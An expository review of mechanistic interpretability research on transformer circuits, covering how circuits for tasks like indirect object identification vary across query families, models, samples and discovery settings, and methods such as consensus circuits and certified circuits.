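The families were hardest to tell apart when the team compared nodes, easier with edges, and easiest with edges and channels. For sentences with different wordings, the model often uses much the same heads and MLP blocks but connects them differently or sends different signals along the connections. Comparing components alone would therefore have overstated how much the circuits share.

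With the finest sets, the queries grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small they divided mainly by the order of the two names. Pythia-160M showed little sign of that division, and its queries grouped mostly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B the two name orders were weakly separated, but several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings. The families found in GPT-2 small would therefore have been wrong for Pythia-160M, even though the two models are very similar and were doing the same task.

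To measure how tight these families are, the team computed the average distance between circuits that share a name order or a wording, and divided it by the average distance over all queries. A value of 1 means that circuits with the shared property are no closer together than average.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name order | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
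| Same wording | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

These differences are modest. Even in Pythia-160M, two circuits from the same wording are only 8% to 22% closer than two picked at random from the whole set. For GPT-2 small, the table does not fully match the clustering. The circuits divide most visibly by name order, yet sharing a name order brings them only 2% to 4% closer, while sharing one of the more uniform wordings brings them about 15% closer. Both properties seem to matter, and name order splits the queries into two large blocks that are easy to see.

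Circuit size also affects the distances, because two circuits of very different sizes can't have a high Jaccard index. In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 140 edge-channel pairs for one wording and 647 for another. Even if the larger circuit contained every pair in the smaller one, their index would be only 0.22. Some of the variation in Gemma may therefore come from how many pairs ACC++ finds for a given sentence rather than from a different route.

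### One circuit to stand for a family

To study a family one needs a single object to look at. Franco and colleagues choose the most central circuit, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others:

ĉ = the circuit c in the family that minimises Σᵢ d(cᵢ, c),

where d is the Jaccard distance and the sum runs over every circuit in the family. They call this the representative circuit.

Unlike a consensus circuit, a representative is the circuit of an actual query, so its edges have worked together at least once. But it also includes anything peculiar to that query, and if the circuits in a family differ widely, even the most central one may represent the others poorly. Before relying on a representative, one would want to measure its faithfulness on the other queries in its family.

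Comparing two representatives shows what recurs across families. For each attention head, the team added up the signals coming into it and measured how closely the total pointed in the same direction in both representatives. For the two name orders in GPT-2 small, they found several kinds of relationship:

- Head 9 in layer 5 received almost the same signals in both, so this piece of the computation carries over unchanged.
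- Head 2 in layer 3 in the BABA circuit received nearly the same signals as head 7 in layer 4 in the ABBA circuit. Different heads seem to do the same job here, and a comparison by name would count this as a difference.
- Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, was in both circuits and copied the name in both, but the signals that directed its attention pointed in opposite directions. A comparison by name would count this as a match.

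Overlap between sets of components can understate or overstate how similar two mechanisms are. In Pythia-160M, two wordings, one about people working at a place and one about people commuting to it, fell into separate families, but most of the heads matched one to one and only the words they attended to changed. A single description might well cover both. In Gemma-2 2B, two wordings with overlapping clusters shared only part of their signals. Some heads matched almost perfectly, while others appeared in both clusters' representatives but had nearly unrelated inputs.

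Families suit reuse better than a separate circuit for every query would, because one specification could cover a whole family, with an input condition to identify it. In GPT-2 small, that condition might be as simple as which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, it would have to account for wording, and 15 wordings are weak evidence of how the model would handle a sixteenth. For Gemma-2 2B, no one yet has a condition that identifies the families from the text.

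### Whole components recur, but in every task

Studying a single task such as IOI can't show whether a recurring part is particular to that task or is used in everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across queries of a task, and specific if those parts matter more for that task than for others.

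The experiments used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the query, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five main models have 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. Each task had 1,000 queries for tracing and another 200 for testing.

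Each query's circuit Cᵢ consists of the K% of nodes with the highest scores. The consensus circuit at threshold P is

S_P = all nodes c such that (1/n) Σᵢ 1[c ∈ Cᵢ] ≥ P,

where n is the number of queries and 1[c ∈ Cᵢ] is 1 if node c belongs to the circuit of query i and 0 otherwise. To measure consistency, they ask how much of a typical query's circuit the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

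In the invented example with ten queries, the consensus circuit at 50% is A, B and C. It covers six of the circuits fully and one third of each of the other four, so Reuse@50% is 73%.

The specificity test measures how much accuracy a task loses when a consensus circuit's outputs are set to zero. The specificity gap is the loss from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The gap is large when a circuit matters only for its own task and near zero when every task needs it.

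The necessity score measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a consensus circuit. It is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random control set, divided by the model's original accuracy. The control set comes from outside the circuit and has the same size and mix of parts as it.

Li and Subramani ran the experiments twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The table gives the results for K = 10% and P = 50%.

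| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Components recur, but removing another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing a task's own neurons harms it far more than removing another task's, but few of them recur across queries. The consensus circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons in a typical query's circuit. Replacing the removed outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

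Chance doesn't explain the high reuse of components. If each circuit were a random 10% of the components, almost none would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, so Reuse@50% would be close to zero.

However, 88.6% is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it seems, because the 50% threshold is lenient. If the ten invented queries were split evenly between two different circuits, all five heads would reach the threshold and Reuse@50% would be 100%. Average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. A claim about every query needs a threshold close to 100%, and at 100% the parts common to all the queries make up well under half of a typical circuit.

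A bigger reservation is that Gemma 2 2B's addition circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. The model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains 24 components, and for addition an average of 23.7 of those were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22, so the high reuse in this case means little more than that EAP-IG scores nearly every MLP block higher than any attention head. The necessity figures for Gemma are also hard to interpret, because a circuit with 24 MLP blocks leaves only two for a control set that is supposed to have the same mix of components.

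This also explains the lack of specificity. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the index was never below 0.62. The circuits for IOI and for true-or-false expressions were identical in those models, although the two tasks have no obvious step in common.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks; 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern in inactive heads. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task, such as names in IOI, digits in addition, and truth values in logical expressions. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose.

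They also tested whether the components exclusive to one task's circuit are more informative, by removing only those that did not belong to another task's circuit. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so addition may have some mechanisms of its own even at this coarse level.

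The results also depend on the scoring method, and changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

Li and Subramani's results for OLMo-2-1B, an open model, suggest that recurrence isn't by itself a sign of a learned algorithm. They followed the model through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. With K = 10% and a threshold of 95%, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then declined. The model had little or no skill at the tasks when reuse was highest, and for most of the main training run it did no better than chance on addition, the colour question and the science questions.

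### Finer parts are specific but rarely recur

Li and Subramani tested whether features, which are each meant to correspond to a recognisable concept, are both specific and reused. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. These are networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Features were about as specific as neurons, and their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and over 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Reuse stayed between 2% and 5% for the true-or-false expressions and the science questions. Autoencoders with four times as many features made no improvement.

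Using features makes the circuits smaller, which is a practical advantage. The average consensus circuit contained 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, and removing either circuit had similar effects. Describing 226 features would still be a lot of work, but a person could look at all of them. However, the autoencoder that produced the features failed to account for about half of the variation in the model's internal vectors at the worst layer.

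The most awkward result came from IOI, where 256 features appeared in at least half of the circuits. When Li and Subramani removed all 256, the model still answered every query correctly. When they instead removed the top 10% of features for each query separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from query to query.

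Li and Subramani's results create a dilemma for reusable specifications. A specification about whole components would apply to the next query, but also to nearly any other. The same 24 components matter for both addition and IOI, so listing them doesn't distinguish how the model does each task. A specification about neurons or features would describe something particular to the task, but most of those neurons or features would be missing from the next query's circuit, so someone would have to trace that query anyway.

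Reuse may be higher than Li and Subramani measured, because they computed one consensus per task without first sorting the queries into families. A neuron that was used for every query in a family making up 40% of the task, but for no others, would miss the 50% threshold and count as not recurring. If the tasks contain families like those in IOI, consensus circuits within each family might show much higher reuse. Li and Subramani also compared only nodes, while the families in IOI differed in their edges and the signals those edges carried. They suggest replacing the fixed circuit with a "soft" one that varies across inputs, though a specification would then need a rule for how it varies.

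An algorithm may also recur even when its parts don't. If the features that pick out "Mary" differ from those that pick out "Kelly", but both sets are active under matching conditions and have matching effects, a specification could describe their shared role without specifying which features perform it. Someone would have to show that the different sets do the same job, which counting parts alone can't establish.

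The experiments only cover models of up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading systems, and tasks that end in a short answer. Both limits could affect which parts recur. Li and Subramani leave open whether a larger model has enough capacity to form a stable, separate circuit for each task.

### Heads shared between two tasks

Earlier work was more hopeful about shared parts. If two tasks use the same heads in the same way, a description of how the model does one also covers part of the other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested for this reuse between IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they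 used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it also contains the IOI circuit.

Merullo and colleagues traced both tasks with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. Colored Objects begins and ends much like IOI. In both, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repetition (of the word "pencil" in Colored Objects), and mover heads copy a word into the answer. In the middle, Colored Objects uses three heads that they call content gatherers instead of IOI's three inhibition heads. The content gatherers collect information about what the question asks and direct the movers to the right colour. The seven heads that the circuits don't share are the three inhibition heads, the three content gatherers and a negative mover that matters only for IOI.

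The team tested the role of the content gatherers by blocking them from reading the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no effect.

The model's accuracy of 49.6% is low for a choice among three colours. The team compared the task with IOI and found a likely reason. The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help the movers choose. The team therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and intervening on the negative mover alone raised it to 78.1%.

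This intervention is good evidence that the mechanism found in the IOI task also works in this one when it receives the right input. Making the negative mover attend to wrong answers was bound to help, but the inhibition heads have little direct influence on the answer. The movers changed as expected from the IOI circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The intervention is not a way to improve the model, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong.

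Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind treat shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. The objection is fair for the 78% figure but weaker against the intervention, which tested what the heads do as well as whether they matter. Merullo and colleagues also compared only attention heads, whereas MLP blocks make up much of the overlap in the later study. They point out that the circuit for Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years, shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Heads are apparently more task-specific than MLP blocks.

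A specification for one piece of the circuit could carry over from IOI to Colored Objects. "The movers copy the word they attend to most" would serve both tasks. The rest of each specification would have to be separate, since IOI requires the model to avoid the repeated item and Colored Objects requires it to look that item up. A user would then check the shared piece once and the rest separately for each task.

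### Building larger circuits from smaller ones

If parts of circuits recur across tasks, it might be possible to build the circuit for a complicated task from the circuits for its steps. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) investigated this in *Circuit Compositions* using ten string operations, such as reversing a sequence. These operations suit this question because they are designed to be chained, so the steps of a longer task are known in advance.

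Mondorf and colleagues found that circuits for functionally similar operations shared many nodes. A circuit found for one operation also partly reproduced the model's behaviour on another, a property called cross-task faithfulness. They then combined circuits using set operations such as union, and found that the combined circuits could represent more complex abilities of the model.

Cross-task faithfulness is a more demanding test than overlap because a circuit found on one task has to produce the right behaviour on another. It would also suit query families, where researchers could trace a circuit on one family, run it on another, and measure how much performance remains. However, the string operations are an unusually favourable case because they come from a formal grammar with clean boundaries between steps. In ordinary text, people can rarely say in advance which steps an answer requires.

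### The same task asked in a different way

A user can often pose the same task with either instructions or a few solved examples. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares the two on one task in CodeLlama-13B, which is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model was right 82% of the time with instructions and 89.25% with three examples. For each version, Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over all the edges at once, found a circuit that matched the full model's performance using only 0.03% to 0.04% of the model's edges.

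The two circuits overlapped heavily. The circuit found with examples also performed well when the model received instructions instead, and so did the set of edges common to both circuits. Two random selections of 0.04% of the edges would have almost nothing in common, so size can't explain this overlap, whereas it partly explains the overlap in MLP blocks in Gemma. This is the most encouraging result for reuse on a model this large, because the common edges are few, work by themselves, and still work when the text of the query changes considerably. Testing whether they are specific to this task would require removing them and measuring the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

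The same method has also found separate circuits for predictions that look like the same task to an observer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied a small GPT-2-style model that predicts the next values in several interleaved time series. The paper traced one circuit for the first prediction after a given point and another for the second. Both circuits were accurate, and they had no edges in common.

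Redundancy could explain some of that separation, since the search might keep different edges on different runs when several could do the same job. But a complete lack of overlap is hard to explain by redundancy alone. It matters for anyone who wants to specify answers longer than one token, because the model may not use the same circuit for the second word of an answer, even if that circuit recurs at the first.

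## How much a discovered circuit depends on the examples and settings

Two discovered circuits can differ because the model worked differently in the two cases, or because researchers sampled different queries or used different settings for the discovery method. Only the first kind of difference would call for a separate specification. To recognise it, researchers need to know how much a discovered circuit changes when the model and the task stay the same.

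### Discovery as an estimate from a sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect on query x of replacing the value on edge e with its value from the corrupted query x′. A circuit for a whole task depends on the average of this effect over all queries of that kind,

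μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)].

Nobody can run every query, so a discovery method estimates this average from a sample. The estimate will differ somewhat from μₑ, and because the method keeps only the highest-scoring edges, a small difference can decide whether an edge is included. If the cut-off falls between two edges with averages of 0.101 and 0.099, changing a few queries in the sample is enough to swap which one is included.

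The size of the error depends on how much an edge's effect varies from query to query. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge directly in GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean. So edges matter more on some queries than on others, and the approximation adds noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 queries still has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which can easily change the ranking of edges with similar scores. A larger sample would make the average more precise, but the edge's effect on the next query would be just as hard to predict.

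### Different queries, different circuits

To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on many versions of the same dataset. In one experiment they made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original queries with replacement, so each dataset repeats some queries and leaves out about 37% of the originals. In another they generated new queries of the same kind, and in a third they paraphrased the existing ones. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

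The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The circuit error, in brackets, is the share of queries on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New queries | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
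| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | not tested |

The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new queries and 0.80 for paraphrases. The average circuit error was 44%, 30% and 15%, respectively. The 15% makes paraphrasing look better than it should, because it leaves out the agreement task, where the Llama circuits did worst. Without that task, the error for new queries is 16%.

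Oddly, resampling the same queries disturbs a circuit more than replacing or rewording them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. That may be right, but the error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also rises from 15% to 66% under the bootstrap, which is hard to attribute to repeated queries alone. The circuits in different columns may therefore differ in size or quality.

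The changes also look larger when a circuit is very small. With its default settings, the method found only seven edges for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Replacing one of them lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75, and replacing three lowers it to 0.40. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 69% of queries also describes the model poorly, whether or not it is stable. These results are good evidence against trusting a single run of EAP-IG, but weaker evidence that an accurate circuit would be equally unstable. The perfect agreement score for GPT-2 small is not very informative either, because that circuit has only one edge.

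Circuits were less stable in the larger models. For IOI, the bootstrap index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but below 0.4 in both Llama models, and instruction tuning made little difference. Llama differs from GPT-2 in more than size, so this comparison can't show whether size is the cause.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of the eight combinations of task and model in the table meets this threshold, and its circuit has a single edge.

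### Different settings, different circuits

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed how they computed the circuit. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tried seven configurations, which varied the gradient method, the way of combining scores across queries, and the value that replaced an ablated output. Six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, 19% or 20%, but the circuits themselves differed a lot. One of these six was the median circuit of the whole group, and the other five had Jaccard indices with it between 0.09 and 0.57.

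Circuit size can also change with the configuration. For IOI in the base Llama model, the circuits ranged from 5 to 448 edges, with errors between 59% and 77%.

A larger experiment on GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than by varying several settings and the sample together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so every circuit excluded the same 99% or so of the edges. The circuits varied much more in which of the 464 they included. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% and would make it into a consensus circuit with that threshold.

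The circuit also depends on the corrupted query. One way to create this query is to add random noise to the token embeddings, with the researcher choosing the noise strength. In GPT-2 small, across strengths from 0.01 to 5, the Jaccard index varied most at around 0.2. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing the strength also changes the question being studied, because weak noise may affect different components than strong noise.

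The experiments cover only EAP and its variants. Other methods that average effects over a sample and then apply a cut-off have the same problem, though perhaps to a different degree. The Jaccard index also counts all edges equally, so it could be low even when the important edges are stable and only unimportant ones change.

### The score depends on the test

A natural response is to generate several circuits and keep the most faithful. But the faithfulness score has the same weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any score of this kind:

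- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output;
- whether to replace a value with zero, noise, an average or a value from another query;
- whether to do this at all token positions or only at some;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

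A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Some of the differences look harmless but change what the test measures. Suppose one researcher gives the model a clean query and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, while another gives it a corrupted query and restores the clean outputs of the circuit's components. Both hope to recover the full model's performance. In the first test, the clean signal can only travel through the circuit. In the second, it can also leave the restored components along edges outside the circuit.

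The replacement value has a similar effect. Averages and values from other queries preserve whatever the queries have in common, such as the grammar of an IOI sentence, so the circuit would have to supply that information only if the replacement values were zeros.

Miller and colleagues tested IOI and two other published circuits and found that existing scores were highly sensitive to experimental choices such as what to ablate. They concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's method as well as the circuit. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but scored it by ablating whole heads. A structural specification such as "these 26 heads are enough" must therefore also state what happens to the other heads, and at which positions.

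### When different circuits do the same job

The six Greater-Than circuits with almost equal error suggest that circuits can differ without representing different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this directly with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The words are random, so their meaning doesn't help.

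The team varied how common the words were. They counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and formed four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for length. In four conditions, all the words in a query came from one band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The task is the same in all five, so there is no obvious reason for the model's mechanisms to differ.

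They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the same pruning threshold for every condition within a model. For each condition they drew three new sets of words and queries, which produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret.

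At first, the circuits seemed to be specialised by word frequency, which might have led someone to write separate specifications for rare and common words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and they worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands had 71.7% on rare words.

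| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, same band | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Jaccard index, different bands | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.366 |
| Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | 71% | 67% | 53% | 45% | 14% |
| Benefit of a band's own edges that carries over to other bands | 81% | 93% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

The first row supports the idea that circuits are less stable in larger models, this time within one family and with a different discovery method. The 1B model is a slight exception, possibly because graph size affects stability more than parameter count does. It has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, so its graph has about 10,000 edges rather than 80,000.

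The last row comes from the main test of specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges particular to one band, and measured the gain on each band. If those edges were part of a mechanism for rare words, they should help mostly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

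The paper is not entirely clear about which edges it added. It defines them as edges found in only one condition, but in every model the gain from adding them equals the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit. This suggests that the added set may have contained all of a circuit's edges that were not common to all five conditions. In either case, the edges that distinguished one band's circuit from the others were useful for all bands.

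A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for a band's own queries. It disappeared with zero ablation, but the larger models barely work under that ablation, so this is weak evidence. With mean ablation, the share that carried over fell to 66% in Pythia-1.4B, although the advantage was not statistically significant in any model.

Other tests agree more clearly. In one, the team copied the model's internal vector at the final position from one query's run into another's. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first query's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two queries came from the same band made almost no difference. This test doesn't use the discovered circuits, so errors in discovery can't have produced the result.

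Repeating the discovery within a single frequency band showed that little of the variation between circuits was related to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across all five models, a circuit performed about as well on the test queries from another draw as on those from its own, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without any reliable sign that they compute different things. They attribute it to redundancy. When two routes both work, a small difference between samples can decide which one ACDC keeps. An independent measure of importance placed most band-specific edges near the cut-off or beyond it, and the edges common to all conditions well within it. The results don't show whether the model contains several independent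 routes or a single route that many overlapping subgraphs describe. Exhaustive searches in toy networks had already found many valid circuits for one behaviour.

### How much of the overlap to keep

To find the mechanism behind these varying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, those edges preserved only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, a 60% consensus circuit, which keeps edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the stricter version had lost.

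This complicates the search for a reusable circuit. When several edges can do the same job, each will be missing from some circuits. A specification about every query seems to need a threshold of 100%, which keeps only the edges present in every circuit. That threshold would remove all of the interchangeable edges, and the circuit would lose the step they carry out. The problem gets worse as the model gets more redundant. A better description might require at least one of several edges to be active, rather than name a single edge.

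In the larger models, the parts that recurred included most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying. These two kinds of head also help detect the repeated name in IOI. The band-specific edges more often involved heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Others may have missed this variation partly because evaluations commonly keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. If ACDC keeps the connection from head A to head B and rejects A's connections to twenty other components, an edge-level test cuts those twenty connections, while a source-level test leaves them working.

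For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. This 85-point difference was the largest in the study, and the smallest was 22 points, in the 70M model. A researcher using the source-level test would conclude that the shared edges were nearly sufficient, although most of that accuracy depended on edges that ACDC had rejected. The source-level test can also hide differences between circuits, because circuits with different edges can become almost identical when every component keeps all of its connections.

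Source-level evaluation is a reasonable test of a set of components, but it is misleading when the claim is about the connections between them. A specification that lists particular edges can be tested only at the edge level.

### Would the tests have found a real difference?

A negative result is informative only if the method could have given a positive one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Of the ten small transformers they trained on this mixture, seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers depended on MLP blocks.

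The same discovery method detected the difference in all six. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear division of labour, but they might miss a subtler one, since few natural tasks separate attention heads from MLP blocks so neatly.

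The main result also held on a second task, in which the model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. The circuits differed, but 94% to 99% of the benefit of band-specific edges carried over, and edges shared by at least three conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model to show a reliable advantage for a circuit's own band (1.9 points). Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

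The study covers one family of fairly small models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. The smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the comparison would not show the difference. The team also did not look for specialisation among the features inside a component.

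These results make it necessary to test whether circuits transfer between query families before giving each family its own specification. The IOI families differ in wording and name order, and these differences could well require different computations. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that nobody had run the circuits of one family on the queries of another. If the circuits transferred, one specification might cover both families.

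### Certified Circuits

Instead of measuring instability afterwards, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build a circuit from parts whose selection they can prove to be stable. Their procedure works with any discovery method that selects nodes or edges from a dataset without regard to the order of the examples. For edges, it goes as follows:

1. Delete each query from the dataset independently with probability p_del.
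2. Run the discovery method on the remaining queries and record which edges it selects.
3. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in the paper's experiments.
4. For each edge, count the runs that selected it as votes for inclusion and the other runs as votes for exclusion.
5. Certify the edge as in or out if a statistical test shows that one side's true share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise, abstain.

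The certified circuit consists of the edges certified as in. For these, and for the edges certified as out, the guarantee covers any combination of up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one query, and the brackets mean rounding down. It has a confidence level of 99.9%, because the procedure estimates the votes from a finite number of runs.

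The formula follows from how rarely an edited query takes part in a run. With p_del = 0.9, deletion removes any given query from 90% of the runs. The chance that it removes all of r edited queries is 0.9ʳ, and in those runs the edits make no difference. At worst, every other run changes its vote, so an edge's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. The edge keeps its majority as long as

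τ − (1 − p_delʳ) ≥ 0.5,

and solving this for r gives the formula. For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, log(0.55) / log(0.9) is about 5.7, so the guarantee covers 5 edits. After 5 edits, the share is still at least 54%. A sixth could bring it down to 48%. With p_del = 0.5 the ratio is about 0.86 and the guarantee covers no edits at all, because a single edited query takes part in half the runs.

The deletion rate matters much more than the threshold. With p_del = 0.9, even a unanimous vote would cover only 6 edits, while p_del = 0.99 and τ = 0.95 cover 59. However, the higher deletion rate leaves very little data for each run.

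The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the theorem states, because the proof establishes only that the edge keeps its majority after the edits, not that the certified decision stays the same. If the edge's share falls from 95% to 54%, it still has a majority but is below τ, so someone who reran the whole procedure on the edited dataset might have to abstain on that edge.

### What certification achieved on GPT-2

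Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to find circuits and 100 queries for each task. They tested each circuit on new queries of the same kind and on queries with distracting text inserted. The table compares circuits at the size where each was most accurate. IOI-Hard is a version of IOI with longer prompts.

| Task | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges kept, certified | Edits covered |
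|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 30.0% | 100% | 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI-Hard | 100% | 20.0% | 100% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 50 |
| IOI, distracting text | 99% | 80.0% | 100% | 48.7% | 8 |
| IOI-Hard, distracting text | 85% | 30.0% | 91% | 29.7% | 42 |
| Greater-Than, distracting text | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 0.8% | 59 |

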